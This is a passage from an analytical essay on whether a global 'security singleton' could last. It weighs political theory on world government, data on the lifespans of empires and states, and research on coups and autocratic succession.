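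Political theories about a world state draw on three schools. Realists think that states act mainly to secure their own survival, because no higher authority protects them. After 1945, some realists concluded that nuclear weapons had made this system untenable. James Burnham argued in 1947 that the result would be either the destruction of civilization or a world empire with a monopoly on the bomb. Constructivists, of whom Wendt is the main example, emphasize shared ideas such as honour or recognition. Liberals emphasize institutions and trade, arguing that trade makes war more expensive, that democracies rarely fight one another, and that states tend to keep international institutions because they are hard to create but easy to maintain. Jebari and Adler note that world trade grew from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022, and suggest that a world system, if it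 is likely to come at all, will come within a few centuries.

Jebari and Adler's account of how the system would reduce risk is fairly convincing. It would make great-power war less likely, and with it the large nuclear exchange that could cause a nuclear winter. It would also weaken the rivalry that leads states to develop dangerous weapons carelessly. The Soviet Union, for example, built a biological weapons programme able to produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Jebari and Adler also answer Thorstad's point that a united world would care at most twenty times as much about human survival as a large nation does now. They expect the benefit to come from removing the reasons for arms races, which doesn't require anyone to care more about survival. I think this is a good answer.

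They say much less about whether the system would last. They accept that the time of perils hypothesis may fail if the system breaks down after a few centuries, but reply that several theorists of such systems consider them stable. Wendt thinks this of a world state, Francis Fukuyama of a world of liberal democracies, and the political scientist Daniel Deudney of a system for the mutual control of weapons, at least while Earth is the only geopolitical actor. They cite these views but give little independent argument for them.

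The three beliefs also conflict. Wendt thinks only a world state can be stable, so he would expect a union of sovereign democracies to fail or turn into something else. Deudney thinks a centralized world state would be dangerous and unnecessary. Jebari and Adler can reasonably treat the versions as interchangeable when they ask whether extinction risk would fall, since all of them reduce great-power war, but not when they ask how long the reduction would last. If Wendt is right, most of the arrangements that count as a world system are temporary.

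The forces that create a world system also do not necessarily maintain it. Fear of war may lead states to unite, but a successful system removes that fear, and after a few generations its members may wonder what they are paying for. The liberal argument that cheap institutions persist may well explain why states keep a trade tribunal, but the same reasoning might count against preventive policing, which would be expensive and unpopular.

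Jebari and Adler conclude only that their argument makes it more likely that the coming centuries, and perhaps millennia, are survivable. By Thorstad's arithmetic, a few safe millennia followed by a return to the old level of risk would add very little by the standards of people who hope for a billion years. But Jebari and Adler suggest that a world system would give civilization time to find other ways to reduce risk, in which case the system would not have to last. They give reasons why such a system might arise and would lower risk while it stood, but they do not show that it would be permanent.

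### Kant's despotism

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant treated a world republic as the ideal but thought it out of reach, and proposed a federation of free republics that would not have a state's power over its members. He feared a universal monarchy, in which one power absorbs all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his prediction that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that "a soulless despotism, after crushing the germs of goodness, will finally lapse into anarchy". He thought that differences of language and religion helped prevent such a monarchy by keeping peoples apart, and that a sound peace would rest on a balance between vigorous competitors. In a supplement to the essay, *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, he describes nature as producing harmony among people through their discord.

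This would be the worst possible sequence for a security singleton. People would lose their freedom to the authority and then lose its protection, perhaps after centuries in which they had forgotten how to govern themselves.

Kant expected a world government to collapse because of the distances involved. An eighteenth-century emperor had to rule remote provinces through governors whose letters took months to arrive. Wendt replies that modern technology can project force worldwide, and that large democracies already cope with distance through representation and by leaving many decisions to local governments. This is a good answer to Kant's prediction of anarchy but a much weaker one to his prediction of despotism. If cameras and fast communications let a despotic world government see everything, it might never collapse as Kant predicted, which makes his forecast of tyranny more alarming. He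 could still be right about collapse for another reason, since the realist Kenneth Waltz thought opposition to a world government might lead to endless civil wars.

Deudney has a different reply to Kant, which Campbell Craig describes in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008). He argues that governments have always used foreign threats to justify heavy taxation, conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so it would lose its best excuse for repression and could remain small.

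That may be true of world government in general, but it doesn't fit a security singleton, which exists because of a threat. Anyone might be building a forbidden weapon, the danger may never end, and officials could plausibly refuse to publish the evidence because it would teach people how to build one. This would give them an unusually strong excuse for repression. Deudney (2024) himself gives this worry some support in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, where he notes that counter-terrorism erodes individual rights and that maintaining nuclear arsenals has made states more secretive and less accountable to their voters.

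### What a world without rivals loses

In his 2005 note, Bostrom lists ways the outside world can correct an ordinary state that goes wrong. Competitors may overtake it if it stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Science and technology from abroad may gradually reach it, and more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of this would happen to a bad singleton. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom describes the result as a world order with a single point of failure, because an ideology or interest group that captured the one government would control the whole world.

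In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin (2017), who supports open borders and dislikes nationalism, objects to a world government mainly because people could not emigrate from it. He argues that moving is often a better way to choose a government than voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study policy, whereas people deciding where to live have a strong reason to learn about their options because they will get what they choose. Voters in a world democracy would have even more to learn and even less influence. Somin concedes that a world government might make it easier to move between countries, which would help people escape bad local policies but not the world government's own.

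A security singleton rules out exit by design, since it cannot leave any territory unpoliced. But if it kept to its narrow tasks, states could still compete on taxes, schools and most other things, and people could still choose among them. Somin's objection would then apply to little beyond surveillance and weapons control. He doubts that any central government would stay so limited. The federal governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have greatly expanded their power over time, and he thinks constitutional safeguards tend to give way in a crisis.

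Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could preserve a variety of societies within its borders, so that people could compare them, move between them and copy what worked. This would help a well-meaning government avoid stagnation, but a bad government could abolish the variety whenever it became inconvenient. None of the societies could invade or outcompete the central government.

Somin's greatest fear is a totalitarian world state. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the example of freer countries helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe, but a global regime would face neither threat. Somin cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who adds that new technology could ease the problem of succession. Somin thinks the chance of global totalitarianism in the century or two after a world government forms is far below 50 per cent, but he considers ordinary dictatorship more likely. He imagines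 a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance per year of becoming a dictatorship, and puts the chance over a century at 37 per cent, a figure repeated in the later Cato Institute version of his essay. That is actually the chance that the democracy survives, so the chance of dictatorship is 63 per cent, which makes his case stronger.

But rivals bring down good governments as well as bad ones, by conquering them, subverting them or frightening them into giving emergency powers to people who never return them. Russia's brief democratic opening in 1917 ended in the middle of a world war. A world government without rivals has one less cause of collapse and one less cause of reform, so it should last longer whether it is good or bad. The important question is whether the absence of rivals prolongs good governments more than bad ones.

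Suppose that in a world with rivals, a good government has a 1 per cent chance per year of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 5 per cent chance per year of reforming. Good governments then last 100 years on average and dictatorships 20, so people spend a sixth of the time under dictatorship. If unification made both changes a tenth as likely, that share would not change, but good governments would last 1,000 years on average and dictatorships 200. Founders who start with a good government and need it for only two centuries would benefit, because the chance that it stays good throughout would rise from 13 to 82 per cent.

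Suppose that unification makes reform fifty times rarer but the fall into dictatorship only twice as rare. Good periods would average 200 years and bad ones 1,000, so people would spend five-sixths of the time under dictatorship. These numbers are made up, but an unequal effect seems more likely than an equal one. Most of the correctives on Bostrom's list act on states that are already failing, whereas a good government can decay from within whether or not it has rivals. Deudney's point about foreign threats counts against this, but only for an authority that can't use hidden weapon-makers as a substitute for those threats.

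Rivals also expose a government's carelessness. An army that has neglected its training may discover this in a border skirmish and have time to recover. An inspectorate with no competitor might not discover that its inspections had become lax until somebody used a weapon it had missed.

### Restraint without a sovereign

Deudney wants to escape the danger of war without risking a world tyrant. He belongs to a school he calls nuclear one-worldism, which holds that nuclear weapons have made a system of independent armed states unworkable. Some members want a world state, while others, including Deudney, think states should bind one another instead. As Jebari and Adler describe his plan, states would demobilize their most destructive weapons, separate them and make them slower to use, and several independent authorities would have to agree before anyone could use them. Deudney thinks abolishing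 ballistic missiles deserves more attention, because they can reach any point on Earth in less than an hour. He expects some deterrence to remain even without nuclear weapons, since everyone would know that others could rebuild them.

He calls this a complementary regime. All states, even the strongest, would depend on it for their security, but no sovereign would stand above them. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig doubts that the regime can work without a sovereign. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and a single state that rearmed in secret could threaten the regime. To prevent this, the regime would have to inspect every state and overpower any violator, and Craig asks how it could do so without acquiring the powers of a state. He also thinks that only the United States could lead such a project, and that Russia and China would never submit to it.

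The record of arms control gives Craig some support. Deudney describes how agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union led to large arms reductions at the end of the Cold War, and how these gains have unravelled since about 2000, partly because the United States withdrew from several landmark treaties. He blames the states for failing to maintain measures that had worked. But a system of mutual restraint consists of states maintaining such measures, and would fail if they stopped. The old treaties were partial, however, and no great power depended on them for survival as it would on Deudney's completed regime. Deudney also recognizes that new weapons keep making old agreements obsolete, which would be a permanent problem for any system that has to negotiate every change.

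Whether his regime would be a singleton depends on what it could do. It would have no general power over taxation or territory, two of Bostrom's examples of what a singleton controls. But Bostrom uses "agency" loosely enough to include a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. If the separate authorities reliably acted together against any state that rearmed, and nobody could break the arrangement, they would amount to a singleton over weapons, even without a capital or a president. If one of them could block action against a violator, the world would have no single agency at the highest level and less protection against rearmament.

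The gap is more serious for some weapons than for others. Slowing everything down works reasonably well if rearming takes months and requires large factories, because other states have time to notice and respond, but it doesn't help against a discovery that one person can misuse within hours. Deudney's plan is therefore a plausible alternative to a world state for preventing nuclear war between great powers, but it could not contain "easy nukes" unless states also policed preventively at home and let other states check that they were doing so.

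Dispersing control also involves a trade-off between tyranny and paralysis. Suppose there are five authorities, each with a 10 per cent chance of falling to a hostile faction. If all five must agree before anyone uses force, the faction has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of controlling all of them, but a 41 per cent chance of controlling at least one, which is enough to block the use of force. If any three can authorize force, the chances of a takeover and of a blockage are both about 0.9 per cent. The three-vote rule looks much better if the authorities really are independent, but an ideology that spread through all five at once could defeat either rule.

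## How long states, empires and other institutions have lasted

Hundreds of states and empires have risen and fallen, and several researchers have measured how long they lasted. Most of the averages are between 200 and 340 years. The researchers disagree about whether an old state is more likely to fall than a young one.

### Constant risk or old age

Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) found that the lifespans of some 40 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600 roughly followed an exponential distribution with an average of about 220 years. Rein Taagepera, a political scientist, had compiled the dates. An exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate, so an empire that had lasted 200 years was about as likely to end in the next year as one that had lasted 20.

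Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Their average lifespan was 298 years, with a median of 210 and a standard deviation of 310. If the risk of ending were constant, lifespans would follow an exponential distribution, which for that average has a similar median (207) and standard deviation (298). A formal test found no significant departure from a constant risk, though Ciliberti notes that this doesn't prove the risk was constant. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, reached a similar result for 87 civilizations, with a risk of 0.35 per cent per year. Harper says that half of them would therefore be gone after about 82 years, but at that rate it would take about 198.

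*The mortality of companies*, by Hamilton, West and colleagues, examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009 and found a roughly constant hazard rate, as with empires.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a state's risk of ending rises for about two centuries and then stays high. It used survival analysis, which estimates the risk of ending at each age among the states that have reached that age. The pattern appeared in both of the databases studied, one of 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, which the researchers built themselves, and the Seshat database of 291 societies (Resilience, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024). States therefore seem to age, but an old state's risk levels off, which has allowed a few to last for millennia, whereas a person's risk of dying doubles every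 six or seven years (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023).

Scheffer and colleagues had far more cases than Arbesman, so they could detect a pattern he might have missed. But some of the apparent ageing may reflect which states are in the data. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, warns that historical databases may over-represent long-lived states. If historians have overlooked many states that collapsed within a few years, young states will look safer than they were.

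The rules for the researchers' own database may add to this bias. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) includes a state only if its institutions could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. That definition is sensible, but it excludes conquests that fell apart as soon as the conqueror died. Ciliberti's list, which includes several empires that lasted only a few years, such as the Third Reich, fits a constant risk well. It is plausible that the risk rises as states age, but these studies don't establish it.

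### From lifespans to risk per century

Luke Kemp, who compiled the MOROS database, published *Goliath's Curse*, a book on societal collapse, in 2025. According to a news report on NZCity, he puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and that of an empire of more than a million square kilometres at 155. If the risk of ending is constant, an average lifespan of T years implies a 1 − e^(−100/T) chance of ending in any one century.

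| Source of the estimate | Average lifespan | Chance of ending per century |
|---|---|---|
| Arbesman, about 40 empires | 220 years | 37% |
| Ciliberti, 168 empires | 298 years | 29% |
| Harper, 87 civilizations | 286 years | 30% |
| Kemp, states in general | 326 years | 26% |
| Kemp, the largest empires | 155 years | 48% |

Ciliberti's rate for empires is about 4,000 times the 0.007 per cent per century that would give an authority an even chance of lasting a million years. An authority only as durable as those empires would have a 3.5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about 3 chances in 10^15 of lasting ten thousand.

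The prospects are much better for a temporary authority such as Neyman's night watchman. At Ciliberti's rate, it would have a 71 per cent chance of surviving its first century. If states age, its chances are better still. For example, if the yearly risk climbs steadily from zero to 0.5 per cent over the first two centuries and then stays there, the chance of surviving the first century is 88 per cent, even though the average lifespan is 292 years, almost the same as Ciliberti's. The chance of lasting a thousand years is only about 1 per cent. The dispute about ageing therefore matters a great deal to anyone planning a temporary authority but very little to anyone planning a permanent one, because old states kept falling at a high rate on either account.

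Kemp's figure for the largest empires is discouraging for a world authority, which would be larger than any of them. But size may not be why those empires were short-lived, since many of them grew through rapid conquest. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, found that states which expand more slowly tend to last slightly longer.

Taagepera measured how long a state stayed above half its peak size. The median for large states was 130 years, and it did not change over five millennia. In that time, the size of the largest state rose from about 250,000 square kilometres (newly unified Egypt) to 35 million (the British Empire). Better administration and communications allowed states to rule far more land but did not help them hold it longer.

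### Why states might age

Scheffer and colleagues suggest four possible causes of ageing: environmental damage, increasing complexity, growing inequality, and institutions that extract wealth from the population. They did not test which was responsible. As evidence that societies lose resilience, they cite the Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States, who went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time. Many complex systems recover more slowly as they approach a breakdown, but four crises in one farming society are weak evidence about states in general.

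Complexity has received the most attention. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, rules and infrastructure, and that each addition brings less benefit than the one before. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, turn this idea into an equation,

dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt)),

where x is the empire's territory, r sets the pace of expansion, and α is the rate at which the burden of administration grows. With t counted from the year of the empire's greatest extent, the bracket is positive before that year and negative after it, so the empire grows and then shrinks. The curve fits fourteen empires. In the British case, the Colonial Service expanded from roughly 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, which is close to the growth rate that the fitted curve implies.

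This is weak evidence that administration destroys empires. Any positive α makes an empire rise once and then decline, so the model could not have represented one that lasted. The fourteen include Nazi Germany, Imperial Japan and Napoleonic France, which enemy armies defeated. Roman and colleagues also smoothed out sudden losses of territory because they thought these were probably quirks of record-keeping. These included Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its area between 1820 and 1822, which was real and resulted from Brazil's independence.

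Ciliberti found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically collapsed suddenly, while still near their greatest extent, and that only longer-lived empires shrank noticeably first. A security singleton that failed this way would give people little warning that its protection was about to end.

*Bureaucracy as Liability*, a study of 372 societies between 3400 BC and AD 1987, tests the effect of administration more directly. It reports that societies with more complex bureaucracies had a 146 per cent higher risk of collapse. Administrative officials were associated with a higher risk and professional courts with a lower one. This doesn't show that the officials caused the collapses, because a state in trouble may hire more of them. The association between complex bureaucracy and collapse also disappears after 1500, which is mildly reassuring for an authority that would need many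 inspectors.

Kemp blames the collapse of states on the way they hold power. According to Ikenberry's (2026) review of *Goliath's Curse*, the causes Kemp identifies include territorial overreach, inequality, corruption, environmental degradation and poor leadership. Kemp calls large states "Goliaths" because one group dominates the rest through its ability to inflict violence. In Wismayer's account, *Humanity's Endgame*, Kemp thinks they grow out of three conditions: resources that are easy to seize and store, weapons that a few people can monopolize, and land that is hard to leave. He argues that such hierarchies favour ruthless and narcissistic people and tend to bring about their own collapse.

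A security singleton would meet two of those conditions in an extreme form, because it would control the most destructive weapons and nobody could move beyond its reach. If Kemp is right, the powers that made it secure would also attract the people most likely to ruin it. That attraction might be weaker if the authority kept to a narrow task, since there would be less to loot than in an ancient state that lived on grain taken from peasants.

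Kemp also thinks that collapse was often good for ordinary people. Skeletons suggest, for example, that people in Latin Europe grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. But the collapse of a world authority could be more dangerous, because it could allow someone to build a weapon that kills billions, which nobody could do in the fifth century.

### What counts as an end

All of these averages depend on when a state began and ended, which historians often dispute. Crusaders seized and partitioned the Byzantine Empire in 1204, and the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453, so its end could be placed at either date, a difference of 249 years. Scheffer and colleagues use a range of estimates for such cases.

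In Kemp's database, a state can end through total collapse, the rise of a new ruling elite or a change in the form of government, as when Rome went from republic to empire. A new elite that captured a security singleton might keep every inspector at work, while a total collapse would leave dangerous technologies unguarded. The average lifespan of a state therefore doesn't measure how often protection would lapse.

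Kemp left out 30 societies because he was unsure whether they were states or when they began and ended. They include Elam, in what is now Iran, and Venice, both among the five longest-lived on Ciliberti's list. Leaving them out probably lowers the average lifespan, while missing the shortest-lived states raises it. Ciliberti's source treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one.

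Taagepera counted successive regimes on much the same territory as a single state if the gap between them was less than 30 per cent of the first regime's duration. After a regime of 300 years, a gap of almost 90 years would not count as an end. That may be reasonable for a historian, but 90 years without a world authority would carry an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe, at the 20 per cent risk per century used earlier for lapses.

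The record is also too short to show that any kind of institution is very durable. Ciliberti's 168 empires lasted about 50,000 years in total. Even if none of them had failed in that time, statisticians could have ruled out only failure risks above about 0.6 per cent per century. An authority would need a risk less than one-eightieth of that to last a million years.

### China, the Catholic Church and the Japanese imperial house

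The lifespans of individual Chinese dynasties look ordinary. The Tang, Ming and Qing each ruled for between 260 and 290 years. But as a single state, China lasted extraordinarily long, from its unification by the first emperor in 221 BC to the abdication of the last in 1912. Individual emperors' reigns were much shorter. Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, found that reigns ended at a constant rate throughout this period, and that half were over within ten years.

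The written language and a core territory also persisted, as did the belief that one ruler should govern everyone. Under the doctrine of the Mandate of Heaven, heaven withdrew its support from a bad ruler, so a successful rebel could claim to be the rightful emperor. This gave ambitious rebels a reason to take over the whole state instead of breaking away. But much else changed. Mongol and Manchu conquerors founded dynasties, the Qing came to rule roughly twice as much land as the Ming, and the official philosophy shifted from the first emperor's harsh Legalism to Confucianism.

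China reunified repeatedly, but often only after a long division. It was divided from 220 to 280, from 316 to 589, from 907 to 979 and from 1127 to 1279, a total of 557 years, or about a quarter of the whole period, not counting shorter civil wars. If each century of division had carried a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and unity had removed all risk, China would have had only a 29 per cent chance of surviving to 1912. With no unity, the chance would have been below 1 per cent. A tradition of reunification is valuable, but a security singleton would need to reunify much faster than China did.

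Such a tradition is also unusual. According to The Loop's *World population boom and stall*, the Han, Roman and Kushan empires together governed more than half of humanity around AD 100, and all three broke up within a few generations. Later rulers reunited China, but nobody restored the Roman or Kushan empire.

The Catholic Church has kept its name, its central office and its stated purpose of saving souls. Catholic tradition counts more than 260 popes since Saint Peter, though many historians doubt that one bishop led the church in Rome before the second century. The core of the creed dates from the fourth century. But the popes, who ruled much of central Italy from the eighth century until 1870, now rule less than half a square kilometre.

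Some of its teaching has changed as well. Pope Pius IX condemned a general right to religious freedom in 1864, and the Second Vatican Council endorsed one in 1965. Catholics still argue about whether the council developed the older teaching or contradicted it. People living under a security singleton could likewise disagree about whether a new policy was a deliberate revision or value drift.

The Church also split between 1378 and 1417, when two and then three men claimed to be pope, and it lost its religious monopoly in western Europe during the Reformation. A church can lose members in a schism and survive, but a security singleton cannot leave any territory unpoliced. The Church could also survive without an army under many kinds of government, which would be impossible for an authority meant to overrule governments.

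The Japanese imperial house has kept its family line, its title and many of its rites. Legend dates the first emperor to 660 BC, but historians can trace the line with confidence only from about the sixth century AD. For most of that time, other people have held power. Regents from the Fujiwara family dominated the court from the ninth century, and military rulers called shoguns governed for most of the time between the late twelfth century and 1868. The 1947 constitution makes the emperor a symbol of the state with no powers of government.

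The dynasty's weakness probably helped it survive. A general who could rule in the emperor's name gained legitimacy by keeping him on the throne and had little reason to replace him. A security singleton could last in the same way, keeping its name and headquarters while outsiders decided what its inspectors looked for. A historian might record a thousand years of continuity even though outsiders had controlled the authority for most of that time.

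People discuss these three institutions because they are old, so their ages are weak evidence of how long a new one would last. Some institutions would last this long by luck alone. At Ciliberti's constant rate, about six of his 168 empires should have lasted more than a thousand years, and he names five that did. Two of them, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India, lasted around 2,000 years, though the expected number of empires lasting that long is only 0.2. A few states may have been much sturdier than the rest, or the dates may be wrong, since Kemp excluded Elam as too uncertain.

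### Whether the record is the right comparison

Every state in these studies had outside rivals. The British Empire, the largest, held only about a quarter of the world's land outside Antarctica. Taagepera extrapolated the long trend towards fewer, larger states to a single world state around the year 4000. *More People, Fewer States*, his 2024 book with Nemčok, puts the date at 4600. Both works warn that such extrapolations are not predictions.

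Researchers disagree about how much having no rivals would help a singleton last. Ciliberti thinks empires had to keep adapting to competitors, so surviving for a long time did not make them safer. In Ciliberti's view, large empires usually fell to a rare outside shock such as an invasion or a climate crisis. A singleton would at least not be invaded. But Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist who worked with Scheffer, argues that outside shocks are often just triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether a shock brings it down. If so, a decaying singleton might last longer without invaders, but a drought or a rebellion could still destroy it.

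*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives a more radical reason to doubt that the past is a good guide. It suggests that the world's values might stabilize by default under a combination of conditions that no past society has met. People would no longer die of old age, so new generations would not replace old ones. Technology would be mature, so new inventions would not upset the balance of power. People could cheaply build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and could reliably give it any goal. And no set of values would give its holders a competitive advantage. On this view, past empires and other institutions are the wrong reference class because they were exposed to causes of change that may disappear.

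Those causes were important. Taagepera describes how light cavalry transformed warfare in the Middle East around 600 BC and reached China some 400 years later, where the state of Qin used it to conquer its rivals. However, a security singleton would have difficulty meeting one of the conditions, technological maturity. If it suppressed dangerous research without finishing that research in secret, technology would not mature, and undiscovered inventions would remain a threat to it.

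Removing one cause of collapse may not make a state last longer. Distant governors used to make themselves independent rulers. Persia reduced this problem with relay stations that sped up messages, and China later divided provincial authority among three officials who watched one another. The largest empires grew from at most 1.1 million square kilometres before 650 BC to 5.5 million under the Persians, but they did not last any longer. Rulers may have used their better methods to take more territory until some other problem stopped them. A world authority would have no more territory on Earth to take, so better methods might help it last longer instead.

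Even so, a world authority would have to remove almost every cause of failure to be likely to last a million years. Eliminating 99 per cent of the risk that Ciliberti measured would raise the average lifespan from 298 years to about 30,000, but the chance of lasting a million years would still be only about 3 in 10^15. For an even chance, the authority would have to eliminate about 99.98 per cent of the risk, including minor causes that historians may never have noticed because larger ones caused the failure first.

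The historical record is the best available base rate for how long a world authority run by human officials would last. Such an authority would face no invaders, which is some reason to expect it to last longer than past states, but its officials would still grow old, quarrel and pursue their own ambitions. The record is a much poorer guide to an authority run by machines that do none of these things. History contains no examples of such machines, so the argument that they could be built has to come from engineering.

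## Succession, coups and the loyalty of the guards

A world authority's own officials could overthrow its leaders, and whoever commanded its inspectors would be especially well placed to do so. Political scientists have studied such coups in autocracies, where a few people already hold the kind of power that a faction would gain by capturing the authority.

### Why successors soften a regime

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asks whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's regime lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat. The other two main regimes, in the Soviet Union and China, changed from within. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and moved towards a market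 economy. Caplan infers that such regimes end because foreign armies defeat them or milder successors take over.

Caplan thinks the successors became milder because they lost faith in their own system when they saw that people in freer countries were plainly richer and happier. A regime could try to shield its future leaders from this by cutting itself off, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the "totalitarian dilemma" in the extracts that Econlib (2005) published. A world regime would escape the dilemma and, as Somin also noted, no foreign army could defeat it. Caplan therefore thinks the main political danger is movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

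Caplan worries particularly about governments created to meet an emergency. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that he sees fascism and communism as movements that believed only great sacrifices and total control could avert a grave danger to the world. He fears that a threat such as an engineered pandemic could push states into unions built around surveillance. A security singleton is very close to such a union. He gives perpetual totalitarianism a 5 per cent chance within a thousand years.

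Three regimes are a small sample, but Caplan has since suggested a cause of softening that doesn't depend on foreign countries. In a blog post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he argues that revolutions bring ruthless believers to power, while established regimes attract cautious careerists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. One of his readers similarly suggested that a dictator gets rid of everyone nearly as ruthless as he is, leaving only milder people to succeed him. If either is right, a world regime would soften too. This would be a relief to the subjects of a tyranny, but it could be a problem for a security singleton, because careerists who are too squeamish for mass murder may also be too complacent to carry out careful inspections.

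A softer regime can also stay in power for a long time. The Soviet party ruled for 38 years after Stalin's death, and the Chinese party still governs fifty years after Mao's. Caplan's own chapter helps explain why. He thinks totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to hold power and used the rest trying to remake human nature, so a successor could give up that ambition at little risk. Softening can also be reversed, and contact with freer countries evidently doesn't demoralize every generation of leaders. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that China's government has gradually tightened its control over society and removed the limits on its paramount leader's power, despite decades of growth and trade.

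Rulers also lose power through blunders. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examines every democratization since 1800 and finds that theories in which rulers deliberately share or give up power can explain at most about a third of them. It attributes most of the rest to rulers' errors. Caplan thinks Mikhail Gorbachev made such an error, not realizing how dangerous his reforms were to his own position until only mass murder, which he was unwilling to commit, could have saved it. The leaders of a world regime could make similar mistakes, though they could also study Gorbachev's.

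### Who removes autocrats

Caplan's two checks are much less prominent in records of how individual leaders lost power. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who were removed by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, a count that excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish what happened to 303 of them.

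| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Removal by insiders from the inner circle, the government or the security forces is the most common way for a dictator to fall. Leonid Brezhnev, for example, replaced Nikita Khrushchev in this way in 1964. A world authority would still have insiders, so this danger would remain. Foreign intervention would certainly disappear, but it accounts for only a twentieth of dictators' falls.

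That comparison probably understates the effect of having no rivals, because foreign governments have sometimes encouraged coups. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, found that since the Cold War, coups have accounted for a smaller share of autocrats' falls and revolts for a larger share. They think a change in Western powers' aims is almost certainly part of the reason. Svolik's table also can't settle Caplan's question about successors, since Stalin and Mao died in office and so do not appear in it.

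Svolik's explanation of how some dictators escape their allies' control is more worrying for a world authority. A new dictator usually depends on allies, who can threaten to remove him if he takes more than his share of power. But they can't be sure a rebellion would succeed, and a failed one is very dangerous for them, so he may get away with taking a little more. Each time he does, rebelling becomes harder. Eventually he may become what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer credibly threaten. Svolik expects this to be rare, because allies often rebel in time, but it has happened in dictatorships of every kind.

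Established autocrats tend to rule for a long time and then lose power for reasons unrelated to their allies. A foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died in old age after a stroke. Of these three threats, the ruler of a world authority with good surveillance might face only old age.

Svolik finds that committees and ruling councils make this outcome less likely if they meet regularly under fixed rules, because members can see when the leader is taking more power than agreed. The founders of a security singleton would want such a council, but they would also want to keep the details of dangerous weapons secret. A leader who decides which colleagues may see those details can use the secrecy to hide other things from the council.

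How an authority is founded may matter too. According to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, 51 per cent of the 308 leaders who came to power irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also lost it irregularly, compared with 14.5 per cent of the 1,472 who took office by regular means. Part of the difference must come from countries where coups are common for other reasons, but a general who seizes power also shows other generals that it can be done.

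People who seize power may also promise to give it back. Officers in Guinea-Bissau took over in November 2025 and announced a one-year transition to civilian rule. On the first anniversary of the coup, they postponed the elections for about two more years, saying that conditions were not yet right (Sambu 2026, *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028*). They had already held a referendum that expanded the president's powers. A transitional authority such as Neyman's night watchman would have an even better excuse for delay, because nobody could prove that all the hidden weapon-makers were gone.

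### When the regime outlives its leader

The fall of a leader need not interrupt an authority's work. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the formal or informal rules that determine which group its leaders come from and who influences policy. Egypt kept the same regime when Hosni Mubarak succeeded the murdered Anwar Sadat, because both belonged to the same inner circle. Iran changed regimes in 1979, when clerics replaced the Shah, although it was an autocracy before and after.

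Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. If a security singleton changed leaders but kept the same regime, its inspectors might hardly notice. If a new autocracy captured it, their work might or might not be interrupted. A change to democracy could improve life under the authority, but a democratic government might also vote to abolish it.

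The risk that a leader or a whole regime falls depends heavily on who controls the regime. Ruling families lose their leader by force in about 5 per cent of years and lose the regime in about 2 per cent. Military regimes lose their leader in 16 to 20 per cent of years and collapse in about 13 per cent. Where one man dominates the regime, the rates of losing the leader and losing the regime are similar, because little holds it together once he has gone.

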